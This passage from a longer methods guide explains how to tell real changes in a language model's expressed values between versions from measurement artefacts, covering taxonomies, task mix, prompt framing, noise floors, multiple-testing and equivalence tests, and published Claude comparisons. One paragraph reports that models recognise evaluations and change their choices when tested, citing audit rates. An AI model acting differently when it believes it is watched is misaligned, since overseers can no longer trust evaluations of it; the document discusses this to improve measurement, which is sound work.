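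### What label validation can establish

Huang and colleagues had six people check the labels for 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The reviewers considered which values they would have named themselves, then judged whether the model's labels covered these and whether its reasoning inferred too much or too little. The labels passed in 98.8% of cases, with a margin of error of 3.3 points.

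This is good evidence that the labels were reasonable descriptions of the conversations, but much weaker evidence that another labeller would have chosen the same ones, because a reviewer could accept both "accuracy" and "rigor" for the same answer. The 98.8% is therefore compatible with the much lower agreement between people in the Russian study, where each person had to choose one value from ten. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their reviewers agreed with one another. With about four labels per conversation, the 80 conversations had only about 320 labels, so the reviewers never checked most of the 3,307 values.

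Huang and colleagues point out that using Claude to judge Claude's answers could make the labels more accurate as well as more biased, since Claude may recognise the principles behind those answers. A general tendency to find helpfulness would have little effect on a comparison of two versions, as long as it applied equally to both.

That condition is harder to defend for Anthropic's July 2026 study, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled its own conversations as well as those of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It may detect warmth more readily in its own style, or miss it because that style is familiar. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out remaining language bias. Anthropic also notes that the results match how people describe the models. The Decoder objects that some of those descriptions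 came from Anthropic, although the company also cites users who had noticed that Opus 4.7 hedges more. Labelling with another company's model would be a stronger check.

### Rebuilding or freezing the taxonomy

An analyst who clusters each version's values separately may get different parents for the same specific values. Unlike most labelling errors, this affects the coarse level most. "Transparency" accounted for roughly 4% of all labels in Huang and colleagues' sample. If one run of the algorithm placed it under epistemic values and the next under social values, about 4 percentage points would move between two of the five top categories, even though the labels had not changed.

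Matching categories by hand afterwards, as Huang and colleagues did for tasks, only partly solves this. They paired a category for software development and systems engineering with one for software development and debugging, so some of the difference between the models could come from the category boundaries.

Using one fixed taxonomy for both model versions, with each value's definition and parent unchanged, avoids the problem but can cause a new value to be labelled as an old one. Suppose the newer version starts advising users to run fewer searches to save electricity. If the closest label is "efficiency", the labeller may choose it, and the analyst will then report a rise in a practical value even though the new consideration is environmental.

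An extra category for values not on the list helps, provided the labeller also writes a short description of each one. The analyst can then add any value that recurs in the descriptions to the list and relabel both versions. If the extra category's share grows, the combined share of the values on the original list must fall, which could look like a general decline in those values.

A taxonomy built only from conversations with the older version will tend to fit that version better than the newer one. Where possible, the analyst should build the taxonomy from equal numbers of conversations with each version and freeze it before comparing the versions. Keeping the original conversations, if privacy rules allow, also lets the analyst relabel them all when a company withdraws the labelling model.

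### Changes in how people use the model

Two versions of a model can express different values because people ask them for different things. In Huang and colleagues' Claude 3 Opus sample, 17.2% of tasks were academic writing and 15.3% were creative writing. Opus's answers could therefore have looked more academic than those of a model given fewer academic tasks, even if both would have responded identically to the same requests.

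The size of this effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose both versions express "academic rigor" in 30% of academic conversations and 2% of all others. If academic writing makes up 5% of the older version's conversations and 17% of the newer version's, the value's overall prevalence is

older version: 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%

newer version: 0.17 × 30% + 0.83 × 2% = 6.8%

A change in the mix of tasks can double a value's measured prevalence without any change in the model's behaviour. This affects specific values tied to one kind of task the most. Broad categories are often steadier because other tasks call for related values such as accuracy, but a large move from coding to fiction would affect them too. Huang and colleagues found that "transparency", "helpfulness" and "thoroughness" varied least between tasks, so a change in one of these is less likely to be due to a different mix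 of tasks.

One remedy is matching, which means comparing the versions only within the same task. To get an overall figure, the analyst can then weight the newer version's results by the older version's mix of tasks. In the example, this gives 3.4% for both versions.

Matching conversations by task can also show that a difference depends on the task. Opus strongly supported users' values in 43.8% of conversations, compared with 27.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In creative writing, the figure for Opus was 58.7%, against 40.2% in the main sample, which was mostly 3.5 Sonnet. In software development, the figure was slightly lower for Opus, at 10.2% against 12.5%. The mix of tasks therefore doesn't fully explain the overall gap. Huang and colleagues matched only these two tasks, leaving out academic writing, the most common use of Opus.

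Task categories can also be broad or narrow. Two model versions matched on "creative writing" may still differ if people use one for romance and the other for horror. Matching on narrower categories reduces this problem but leaves fewer conversations in each group.

Anthropic's 2026 study sampled equally from each model and language to remove some differences before the analysis. Claude expressed the most caution in English, so without this step a model with more English-speaking users could have seemed more cautious. The study used statistical controls for other differences. Such controls usually use a regression to estimate how often a value would appear in a given kind of conversation. The analyst then compares how far each version departs from that estimate.

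Statistical controls can remove only the differences that someone has recorded, and they can also remove part of the model's real effect. For example, a warmer version may encourage users to talk about their feelings, and they may then express more personal values. Controlling for those values would hide some of the change that the warmer version caused. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels do not record whether the user or the model expressed a value first. Taking the controls only from the user's opening message would avoid most of this problem.

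Sending the same opening messages to both versions removes differences in use, at least for the first answer. When that isn't possible, the analyst can compare two weeks of conversations with a single version. If the analyst finds "drift" between those weeks, the same amount between versions would not be convincing evidence that the model's values had changed.

### Changes in how researchers ask

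The wording of a prompt can change which values a model expresses. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to alter the value rankings of eight models with six kinds of prompt, including direct instructions, personas and persuasion. Describing a scenario worked best, and large models were much easier to influence than small ones. If a new version of a model is larger than the old one, a prompt that contains a scenario may therefore shift its expressed values further. The analyst would then see a difference in values that was mainly a difference in how strongly the two versions respond to prompts.

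More recent commercial models are also sensitive to framing. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. Mentioning a country often changed the answers substantially, and the effect depended on whether the prompt told the model that the user came from that country, asked it to play someone from there, or asked it to predict how people there would answer.

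Even an unrelated conversation before the questionnaire can change a model's answers. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) compared the effect of changing the conversation's topic with changes in people's values over time, using studies that had followed 20-year-olds for eight years and 10-year-olds for two. Some models playing a character were less stable from one topic to another than the people had been over those years. The models are now old, so the size of the effect may differ today, but starting every questionnaire in a new conversation takes little effort.

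Broad value profiles seem to change less than specific answers do under ordinary changes of prompt. Rozen and colleagues found the same average order of values with several prompts, although a plain questionnaire often produced inconsistent answers to items about the same value. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) measured five broad factors, including risk-taking and social responsibility, with two very different sets of prompts, one taken from psychological tests and the other designed to provoke unsafe answers. The correlation between each model's two profiles averaged 0.87. This suggests that a model's general profile is fairly stable across prompts, but even with a correlation that high, one of the five factors could differ noticeably.

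The way researchers read an answer can also make a model's values appear to drift. Shen, Singh and colleagues compared methods that use the probabilities a model gives to each option with methods that use the text it generates, in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*. Suppose an update lowers the probability of option A from 55% to 45%, and option B is the only alternative. The probabilities change by 10 percentage points, but if the researcher records only the most likely answer, the model appears to have reversed its position. Sampling the answer repeatedly, with the usual randomness left on, brings the results of the two methods closer together.

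Using an identical format for both versions prevents many of these errors, but the result may hold only for that format. Anthropic has tested several models for what it calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a tendency towards spiritual themes, by letting two copies of a model talk to each other. In this setting, *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* (Korpman, 2026) found spiritual behaviour in only 5% of cases for Opus 4.5, which suggests that it had almost disappeared. But when a single copy produced a monologue, the figure was 98%. In monologues, the behaviour became rare only with later versions, at 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8, and other kinds of monologue could still bring it out.

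Both formats show a decline, but it appears at different versions. An analyst who used only conversations between two copies would have attributed the change to the wrong update. Changing the taxonomy level would not have prevented this error, because the label "spiritual" was the same in both formats. Measuring in at least two formats and reporting the results separately would have revealed the disagreement.

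Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and some versions recognise tests more often than others. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic said little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model expressed caution in 80% of the transcripts where it was aware of a test and 50% of the others, the gap between 43% and 36% would raise the newer model's rate of caution by 0.07 × 30, or about 2 percentage points, which is small, but many published differences between versions are also small.

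### Checklist

Before attributing a change to the model, an analyst can go through the following checks.

| Possible cause of false drift | Level most affected | Check |
|---|---|---|
| New labeller, prompt or cut-off | Specific values, and broad ones when errors cross categories | Relabel the older version's conversations with the new set-up |
| Labeller misreads one version more often | Either level | Have people label a sample from each version without knowing which is which |
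| Rebuilt hierarchy | Broad categories | Use one frozen taxonomy for both versions |
| Values missing from the frozen list | Specific values, though all shares may fall | Compare how often each version needs the category for new values, and read the descriptions |
| Different tasks, languages or users | Specific values tied to a task | Compare within tasks, reweight to the same mix, and compare two weeks of one version |
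| Different wording or format | Either level | Keep the wording identical and repeat the comparison in a second format |
| One version recognises tests more often | Either level, in tests | Look for the same change in ordinary conversations |

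## Testing whether values changed or stayed the same

Two samples of conversations with the same version of a model will almost never contain exactly the same mix of values. Even after ruling out measurement errors, an analyst needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce. The size of that difference depends on the taxonomy level, because each value has fewer examples at finer levels. Showing that values stayed the same requires a different test from the one used to find a change.

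### Random error at each level

A few values are very common in Huang and colleagues' sample, and most are very rare. The five most common account for nearly 24% of all value labels. Three-quarters of the 3,307 values each appear in less than 0.04% of conversations, so together they account for at most a quarter of the labels.

For its 2026 study, Anthropic sampled about 103,000 conversations with each model. A value present in 0.04% of conversations would appear in about 41 of them. The study had only about 5,000 conversations for each model in each language, so the same value would appear in about two.

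If a value has prevalence *p* and each version has *n* conversations, then

smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The square root is the standard error of the difference, or its typical random error. Multiplying it by 2.8 gives the size of a real change that a test with a 5% false alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting.

| Prevalence | Conversations per version | Expected cases | Smallest detectable change | Change relative to the value's rate |
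|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 103,000 | 20,600 | 0.5 points | 2.5% |
| 20% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2.2 points | 11% |
| 0.04% | 103,000 | 41 | 0.025 points | 62% |
| 0.04% | 5,000 | 2 | 0.11 points | 280% |

The rare value has the smaller error in percentage points, but its rate would have to change by about 60% of its original level before an analyst could expect to notice, even with 103,000 conversations. When only two cases are expected, the formula is very rough, but the rate would have to increase several times over to be noticed.

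Collecting more data is rarely practical. Detecting a 10% change in a value requires about 1,570 cases per version, which for the rare value means 3.9 million conversations. Merging ten such values into one category gives about 410 cases, enough to detect a 20% change, but only if the values move in the same direction, since opposite changes cancel out.

### The noise floor

Random error also inflates the distance between two sets of shares. Total variation distance adds up the sizes of the differences regardless of direction, so positive and negative errors don't cancel out. Even two samples from one unchanged version will therefore appear some distance apart. This distance is the noise floor, and it is higher at finer levels because there are more errors to add up.

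*On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (2012) proves that, with *k* categories and *n* labels, the absolute errors in the estimated shares add up to at most √(*k*/*n*) on average. Applying the same argument to two samples of *n* labels each, and halving the sum to get the total variation distance, gives

average distance with no real change ≤ √(*k*/(2*n*)).

The table applies this formula to the four levels of Huang and colleagues' taxonomy, with four independent labels per conversation.

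| Categories | Limit with 5,000 conversations per version | Limit with 103,000 conversations per version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 26 | 2.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 266 | 8.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 3,307 | 28.8 points | 6.3 points |

The actual floor is lower, partly because a few values account for many of the labels, but the pattern is the same. Suppose an analyst with 103,000 conversations per version finds a distance of 5 points across the individual values and 0.5 points across the five top categories. The 5 points could be entirely noise, while the 0.5 points are more than double what chance produces on average, so the larger distance doesn't show that most of the change is at the fine level.

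An analyst can measure the floor directly by splitting one version's data:

1. Randomly divide the older version's conversations into two halves.
2. Calculate the distance between the halves at every level of the taxonomy.
3. Take a random half of the newer version's conversations and calculate its distance from one half of the older version's.
4. Repeat with many random splits, then plot the two average distances for each level.

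The samples in steps 2 and 3 should be the same size, because smaller samples have a higher floor. If an analyst compared the full samples but measured the floor using halves, the floor would be about 1.4 times as high as it should be.

Subtracting the noise floor from the distance between versions gives a rough estimate of the real change, but the estimate tends to be too low. If the true distance is 10 points and every value has changed by exactly one standard error, noise alone would produce a distance of about 8 points. The change and noise together would produce about 11.7, so subtraction would leave only 3.7. Subtraction works better for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends roughly on the squares of small changes, because squared changes and squared errors add up on average. Plotting the measured distance and the floor is safer than reporting only their difference.

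A permutation test shows whether the distance is statistically significant. The analyst pools the conversations from both versions, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the actual distance is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Ignoring how much difference chance alone produces can hide a trend as well as create one. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, studied how differently Republicans and Democrats spoke in the US Congress between 1873 and 2016. There were so many possible phrases that members of one party used many of them more often by chance. Standard methods counted these chance differences as partisanship, so partisanship appeared no higher in recent years than in the past.

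Correcting for this bias changed the result greatly. The chance of correctly guessing a speaker's party from one minute of speech was 54% in 1873–1875 and 57% in 1989–1990, but 73% in 2007–2009. One of the corrections, a leave-out estimator, estimates how partisan each phrase is from the speech of everyone except the speaker in question. An analyst could apply the same idea to model versions by learning how their value labels differ in some conversations, then using those differences to guess which version produced other conversations.

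Most of the increase in partisanship came from changes in how the parties talked about the same topic, such as whether they said "death tax" or "estate tax". Less of it came from changes in which topics they discussed. A study that counted only topics would have missed most of the increase, and a study of broad value categories can similarly miss changes within a category.

### Testing thousands of values

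If a test has a 5% false alarm rate, an analyst who tests 3,307 unchanged values will find about 165 apparent changes. Testing the five top categories, if they are also unchanged, would produce at least one false alarm only about a quarter of the time.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Huang and colleagues used it when they tested which values were unusually common in particular tasks. With 3,307 values, a result had to be at least 4.33 standard errors from what they would expect by chance, compared with 1.96 for a single test and 2.58 for five.

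This correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it makes real changes harder to find. For the rare value with 41 expected cases, the smallest detectable change rises from 62% of its rate to about 114%, so the rate would have to more than double for an increase to be detected. Holm's method gives the same protection but is slightly less strict, because it relaxes the threshold after each significant result. Chetvergov and colleagues applied it to 90 ways a labeller could mistake one value for another, and 16 remained significant.

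An analyst looking for leads may accept some false alarms if most of the findings are real. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can then be used to control the false discovery rate, the average fraction of reported changes that are false, at 5%. It uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 5% × its position in the list / the number of tests, and accepts every result up to that point. With 3,307 tests, the threshold for the hundredth p-value is 0.15%, compared with 0.0015% under Bonferroni.

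Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Testing hypotheses on a tree* that this guarantee applies only to the level at which the analyst ran the tests. Suppose an analyst flags 100 values as changed, and 5 of them are false alarms. If the 95 real changes all fall under five parent categories and the false alarms fall under five others, a report that ten categories changed would be wrong about half of them.

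### Tests that follow the hierarchy

Bogomolov and colleagues developed TreeBH, a procedure that controls the false discovery rate at every level of a taxonomy. It tests the broadest categories first, then tests a category's children only if the category has a significant result. The threshold for the children depends on the share of results that were significant higher up. If the target is 5% and two of five top categories are significant, the target for the children of those two is 5% × 2/5 = 2%. This avoids thousands of tests in parts of the taxonomy where values don't seem to have changed.

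The procedure assumes that if a parent category hasn't changed, neither have its children. This assumption doesn't hold for value taxonomies when the parent test compares only totals, because increases in some child values can offset decreases in others.

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| Universalism | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| Self-transcendence (their parent) | 4,000 | 4,000 |

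Because the parent category's total is identical in the two versions, a top-down procedure would stop there without testing benevolence or universalism. It would miss changes that cancel out, however much data the analyst collected.

One solution is to redefine the parent hypothesis. Bogomolov and colleagues mainly consider cases where the parent hypothesis is that none of the children has changed. They calculate its p-value from the children's p-values using Simes's method, which multiplies each p-value by the number of children, divides it by its rank from smallest to largest, and takes the smallest result. In the example, the p-values are about 0.05 for universalism and 0.10 for benevolence. The results, 0.05 × 2/1 and 0.10 × 2/2, are both about 0.10, so that is the parent's p-value. The changes no longer cancel out, but the evidence is weak.

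Directly testing the mix of values within the category is more powerful in this case. Benevolence falls from 62.5% to 60% of the self-transcendence labels, and the standard error of the change is about 1.1 points. The p-value is about 0.02, so the change in the mix is significant at the 5% level even though neither child's change is significant alone. The analyst can test the parent's total separately.

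Biologists face the same problem when they compare communities of bacteria, which they classify into a tree of species and broader groups. Shi and Li (2017), in *A Model for Paired-Multinomial Data and Its Application to Analysis of Data*, developed a test of whether the mix of groups under each parent in the tree has changed. The test accounts for bacteria from the same person being more alike than bacteria from different people, just as labels from the same conversation are related. It also allows some groups to appear together more often than chance would predict, as warmth and encouragement do. The standard model assumes that every pair is negatively correlated.

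When nothing has changed, the tests for different parent categories are roughly independent in large samples, so the analyst can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to their p-values. Tang, Ma and Nicolae (2016) prove a similar result in *A phylogenetic scan test on Dirichlet-tree multinomial model for microbiome data*. They also point out that the shares at the finest level are all unchanged if and only if the mix within every parent category is unchanged. Testing every parent category can therefore find any change, including one that cancels out at a higher level.

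Huang and colleagues' taxonomy has at most 298 branching points, one at the top and one for each of the 5, 26 and 266 categories at the levels below. Testing these takes far fewer comparisons than testing the 3,307 values separately. The narrowest categories contain about 12 values on average, so testing whether the mix within one of them changed involves about 11 independent differences, compared with 3,306 for a single test of the whole list.

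Tests near the bottom of the tree still have little data. Tang and colleagues address this by combining the evidence from each branching point with that from its parent and one of its children, because real changes in bacteria often occur in connected parts of the tree. This may also help with values, but a significant result would then apply to the whole group, not to one category. *A Bottom-up Approach to Testing Hypotheses That Have a Branching Tree Dependence* (2019) instead starts at the finest level and works upwards. A parent's unchanged total therefore cannot block the tests of its children, but the procedure begins where each value has the fewest examples.

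### Showing that values stayed the same

A non-significant result does not show that a value is stable. Suppose a rare value appears in 41 conversations with the older version and 55 with the newer one. The difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 10% fall to a doubling. It would be accurate to report that no significant change was found, but concluding that the value stayed the same would be a guess.

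An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that values stayed the same. Before looking at the data, the analyst chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference they will still call "no change". The test assumes that the real difference is at least as large as the margin, and the analyst can claim stability only if the data make that unlikely. For a single value, the analyst checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test allows a 5% error at each end.

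In the following example, the prevalence of a value rises from 20.0% to 20.4%, and the margin is 1 percentage point in either direction.

| | 5,000 conversations per version | 103,000 conversations per version |
|---|---|---|
| Observed change | +0.4 points | +0.4 points |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.9 to +1.7 points | +0.1 to +0.7 points |
| Ordinary test at 5% | Not significant | Significant |
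| Equivalence within 1 point | Not established | Established |

A sample of 5,000 conversations is too small for the analyst to claim either change or stability. With 103,000, the analyst can conclude that the value has almost certainly changed, but by less than they had decided would matter.

Equivalence is especially hard to establish for rare values. To have an 80% chance of showing that an unchanged value has neither risen by half nor fallen by a third, an analyst would need about 105 cases per version. If the value appears in 0.04% of conversations, that requires about 260,000 conversations with each version.

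An analyst can also test all the shares at one level together. Bastian, Dette and Koletzko (2023), in *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions*, developed a method for this that works with the sum of absolute changes, which is twice the total variation distance, or with the largest change in any one category. It has four steps:

1. Calculate the distance between the two versions' shares.
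2. If it is below the margin, find the two sets of shares that fit the data best while being exactly the margin apart. Otherwise, keep the original estimates.
3. Simulate many pairs of samples from these shares and calculate the distance for each pair.
4. Conclude that the versions are equivalent if the actual distance is smaller than all but the lowest 5% of the simulated distances.

Suppose the margin is a total variation distance of 3 points across five categories, and each version has 20,000 labels. If about half the labels are in categories whose share increases, the simulated distances will vary around 3 points with a standard error of about 0.5 points. The cut-off is then roughly 3 − 1.645 × 0.5, or 2.2 points. An observed distance of 1.2 points would establish equivalence, but 2.5 points would not, even though it is below the margin.

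This shortcut for the cut-off assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), which develops equivalence tests for other measures of distance, warns that tests based on this assumption can produce too many false findings of equivalence when the margin is small. It offers a resampling-based version instead, and Bastian and colleagues' simulations also avoid the shortcut.

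Their method is still unsuitable for thousands of rare values. They prove that it works in large samples with a fixed number of categories, and their simulations used six. At the level of 3,307 values, noise alone could push the observed distance above the margin. Step 2 would then keep the original estimates, which already contain that noise, and step 3 would add more noise. The simulated distances would be larger than the observed one, so the test could declare two versions equivalent when they were not. An analyst should use the method only where the noise floor is well below the margin, and should never claim equivalence when the observed distance is above the margin.

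A category's total can stay stable while the values within it change, so an analyst needs a second equivalence test, for the mix of child values, to claim that those values are stable too. Equivalence at the fine level carries over to broader categories if the margin is a total variation distance, because merging values cannot increase that distance. In practice, with most samples, analysts can establish equivalence only at the coarse level, where opposite changes are most likely to cancel out.

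### Significance and size

Very small changes are statistically significant in very large samples. According to Huang and colleagues, "authenticity" appeared in 6.0% of conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with roughly 300,000 conversations in each sample. The difference is about five standard errors, although rounding in the percentages makes this approximate. It would probably pass even the Bonferroni threshold of 4.33, but it amounts to 3 conversations in every 1,000, which few users would notice.

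With 103,000 conversations per model, Anthropic could expect to detect a difference as small as 0.012 standard deviations between two models' average positions on a value axis. Opus 4.7's lean of 0.24 standard deviations towards caution is about 20 times that size, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the differences between individual conversations.

Comparing p-values across taxonomy levels is misleading. A tiny shift in a broad category can have a far smaller p-value than a doubling of a rare value, because the broad category has more examples. An analyst should report the size of each change and its confidence interval, with the p-value only as a supplement.

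### What to resample

The calculations so far treat conversations as independent, which they often are not. Bootstrapping can account for this if the analyst chooses the right unit to resample. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the original data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the change. After many repetitions, the spread of the results shows the random error.

When calculating shares, the analyst should draw whole conversations, because labels from the same conversation are related. If some users have many conversations, the analyst should draw users instead and keep each user's conversations together. Suppose 500 users each have 10 conversations, and whether a value appears has a correlation of 0.2 between conversations with the same user. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as for independent conversations, so the 5,000 conversations contain as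 much information as about 1,800 independent ones.

Outsiders usually cannot correct for repeat users. Huang and colleagues published value frequencies but not the conversations, and for privacy reasons they worked only with aggregated statistics. Companies could help by publishing confidence intervals that account for repeat users.

In a test with fixed prompts, whether to resample questions or answers depends on the claim. If an analyst asks 500 questions 20 times each and wants to generalize to similar questions, the analyst should resample the questions, because the effective sample size is closer to 500 than to 10,000. If the claim concerns only the questions asked, such as the 57 items of a questionnaire, resampling the repeated answers is enough.

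Chetvergov and colleagues had 20 models label the same 1,000 texts, which gave 20,000 observations. Their standard errors therefore allowed for similarities between results from the same text and from the same model. The odds that a model recognised universalism were 0.40 times those for achievement, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.77. The interval is wide for so many observations, and treating them as independent would have made it misleadingly narrow.

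Sending the same prompts to both versions of a model can reduce the error in the estimated change. Some prompts tend to get cautious answers from any model, and comparing the two answers to each prompt removes that shared variation. If the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with different prompts for each version, so the analyst needs half as many prompts per version for the same precision. Shi and Li's test works with such paired data.

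The last source of variation is training, because training the same model again from a different random starting point could produce somewhat different values. An analyst can ignore this variation when claiming only that one released version differs from another, since users encounter those two particular models. But if the claim is that a new training method makes models more cautious, one model per method is a sample of one, however many conversations the analyst collects. The only way to measure the variation is to train several models with each method.

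## Reading published comparisons of model versions

Studies of how models' values change usually report one level of description in detail and omit others. A reader who wants to know whether a model's broad profile or its specific values have changed often has only partial figures. Simple arithmetic on those figures can still rule out some answers.

### The same leading values at different rates

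Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced 3.5 Sonnet in the same product line, so comparing them is a true version comparison. Huang and colleagues published the ten most common values for each model. A value missing from a model's list can be no more common in that model than the tenth value on the list.

| Value | 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 24.0% | 22.3% | −1.7 |
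| Professionalism | 22.8% | 21.5% | −1.3 |
| Transparency | 18.2% | 15.0% | −3.2 |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 17.0% | +0.4 |
| Thoroughness | 14.5% | 14.2% | −0.3 |
| Efficiency | 6.4% | 8.0% | +1.6 |
| Technical excellence | 6.0% | 7.0% | +1.0 |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 5.7% | −0.3 |
| Analytical rigor | 5.9% | At most 4.9% | −1.0 or a larger fall |
| Accuracy | 5.4% | At most 4.9% | −0.5 or a larger fall |
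| Technical competence | At most 5.4% | 6.6% | +1.2 or a larger rise |
| Adaptability | At most 5.4% | 4.9% | Unknown |

The versions share eight of their top ten values, and Huang and colleagues describe the frequencies as similar. That is a fair description of the ranking, but the rate of transparency fell by nearly a fifth and that of efficiency rose by a quarter. With roughly 300,000 conversations per version, chance is very unlikely to explain either change. Membership of the top ten is a poor guide to change. Adaptability joined the list with 3.7 Sonnet but may have been just as common before, because a value needed 5.4% to make the list for 3.5 Sonnet and only 4.9% for 3.7.

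The fall in transparency is probably not due to users. In the main sample, the user and Claude both expressed transparency in only 0.5% of conversations, so losing all of these would explain only a small part of the 3.2-point fall. A change in the mix of tasks is a more plausible cause, but transparency also fell within the two tasks that the researchers matched, from 5.7% to at most 4.9% in software development and from 1.9% to at most 1.8% in fiction. The fall in fiction could be due to rounding, but the fall in software development suggests that the model itself changed.

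The appendix does not show whether the broad profile changed, because the researchers give the shares of the five top categories only for the pooled main sample. Efficiency, technical excellence and technical competence all rose, while analytical rigor and accuracy fell, which might mean a shift from epistemic to practical values. But helpfulness and professionalism also fell, and thousands of rarer values could have moved either way. Any single value on the list would shift the profile only slightly. With about four labels per conversation, transparency's 3.2-point fall in prevalence is a fall of only 0.8 points in its share of all labels. The five categories may well have been stable, but checking this would require adding up each version's labels by category.

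The researchers publish one complete set of broad figures for each version, but it covers how Claude responds to users' values, not which values it expresses. The seven response types range from strong support to strong resistance and include one for conversations where the user expressed no values. The total variation distance between 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet is 2.9 points, compared with 23 points between 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus.

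Even this small difference between the Sonnets reverses in fiction. Strong resistance fell from 3.0% to 2.1% overall but rose from 9.4% to 10.5% in fiction. Strong support rose from 27.8% to 28.4% overall but fell from 40.2% to 37.2% in fiction. The fiction figures are approximate because the researchers used the main sample, which includes a few other models, to stand in for 3.5 Sonnet. Still, someone who uses Claude to write stories might have found the newer version less accommodating, while the overall figures suggest the reverse.

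Claude 3 Opus belongs to an earlier generation and a line of larger models, so its differences from 3.5 Sonnet are not changes between versions of the same model. The two models share only six of their top ten values. The other four in Opus's top ten are "academic rigor", "emotional authenticity", "harm prevention" and "ethical boundaries", partly because of how much academic writing and fiction people asked it for.

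Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus remains more "values-laden" when the tasks are the same. Their conclusion holds for its strong support of users in fiction, but not for its strong resistance to them. Opus strongly resisted users in 9.5% of all conversations, about three times the rate for 3.5 Sonnet, but did so slightly less often than Sonnet in both matched tasks (7.9% against 9.4% in fiction, and 0.0% against 0.7% in software). The extra resistance must come from other tasks, or from a few users with harmful requests. The comparison also reverses for helpfulness, which was less than half as common in Opus's conversations as in Sonnet's overall, but about twice as common in software development.

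### A broad summary that shows change

Broad descriptions can still detect change. In its July 2026 study, Anthropic reduced 339 values to four axes and still found differences between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The table gives each model's average position on three of the axes, measured in standard deviations of individual conversations, with zero as the average over all three models.

| Axis | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
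|---|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | 0.14 towards deference | 0.09 towards deference | 0.24 towards caution |
| Warmth vs. rigor | 0.17 towards warmth | 0.10 towards rigor | About 0.07 towards rigor (calculated) |
| Depth vs. brevity | 0.14 towards brevity | 0.08 towards brevity | 0.23 towards depth |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the model moved 0.33 standard deviations towards caution and 0.31 towards depth. If positions are roughly normally distributed, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 is more cautious than a random one with Opus 4.6 about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. A user could not identify the version from one conversation, but a company that handles thousands of conversations a day would probably notice the change.

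The axes can show this change because accommodating users less and warning them more both move a position towards caution, whereas the two would cancel out under a single parent category. The axes also came from the same conversations, a third of them with Opus 4.7, so they describe ways in which Claude's answers to real users vary, which may not be true of categories that researchers form by grouping similar meanings.

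Readers cannot tell from the figure of 0.33 alone whether Claude accommodated users less, warned them more, or both. Anthropic also summarises the short descriptions that the labeller wrote for each value. In that summary, Opus 4.7 stood out for flagging risks unprompted, pushing back on false assumptions and giving candid criticism, while Opus 4.6 got straight to the point and stayed within the scope of the request. This suggests that both changes occurred, but the article does not report how often each model showed these behaviours or expressed each of the 339 values.

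The result for rigor is less clear. The profile of Opus 4.7 gives figures only for caution and depth, but its rigor figure can be estimated. The three models contributed equal numbers of conversations, so their positions on an axis should add up to about zero, as they do for deference and depth. That puts Opus 4.7 at about 0.07 towards rigor, slightly below Opus 4.6 at 0.10, although Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as the model that leans most towards rigor. The difference is tiny, so the safest reading is that rigor hardly changed between the two versions.

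Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 are sibling models from different product lines. They differ by 0.27 on the axis from warmth to rigor, nearly as much as the largest change between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Someone who treated Opus 4.7 as an upgrade of Sonnet 4.6 would report a large move towards rigor, but most of that move is the difference between the product lines.

The positions also weight 20 languages equally, although far more people use some of them than others. Claude was most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic. The move towards caution might differ between languages, so the average move of 0.33 may not match what users of any one language experienced.

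### The same archetype with different leading values

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. The survey is not a Schwartz questionnaire, so the researchers had to convert its questions into scores for the ten basic values:

1. They took 242 survey questions and placed each one in 625 backgrounds, which combined five levels of four kinds of social and economic pressure. This made about 150,000 queries per model.
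2. For each query, they recorded the probability that the model gave to every answer on the scale, not only its most likely answer.
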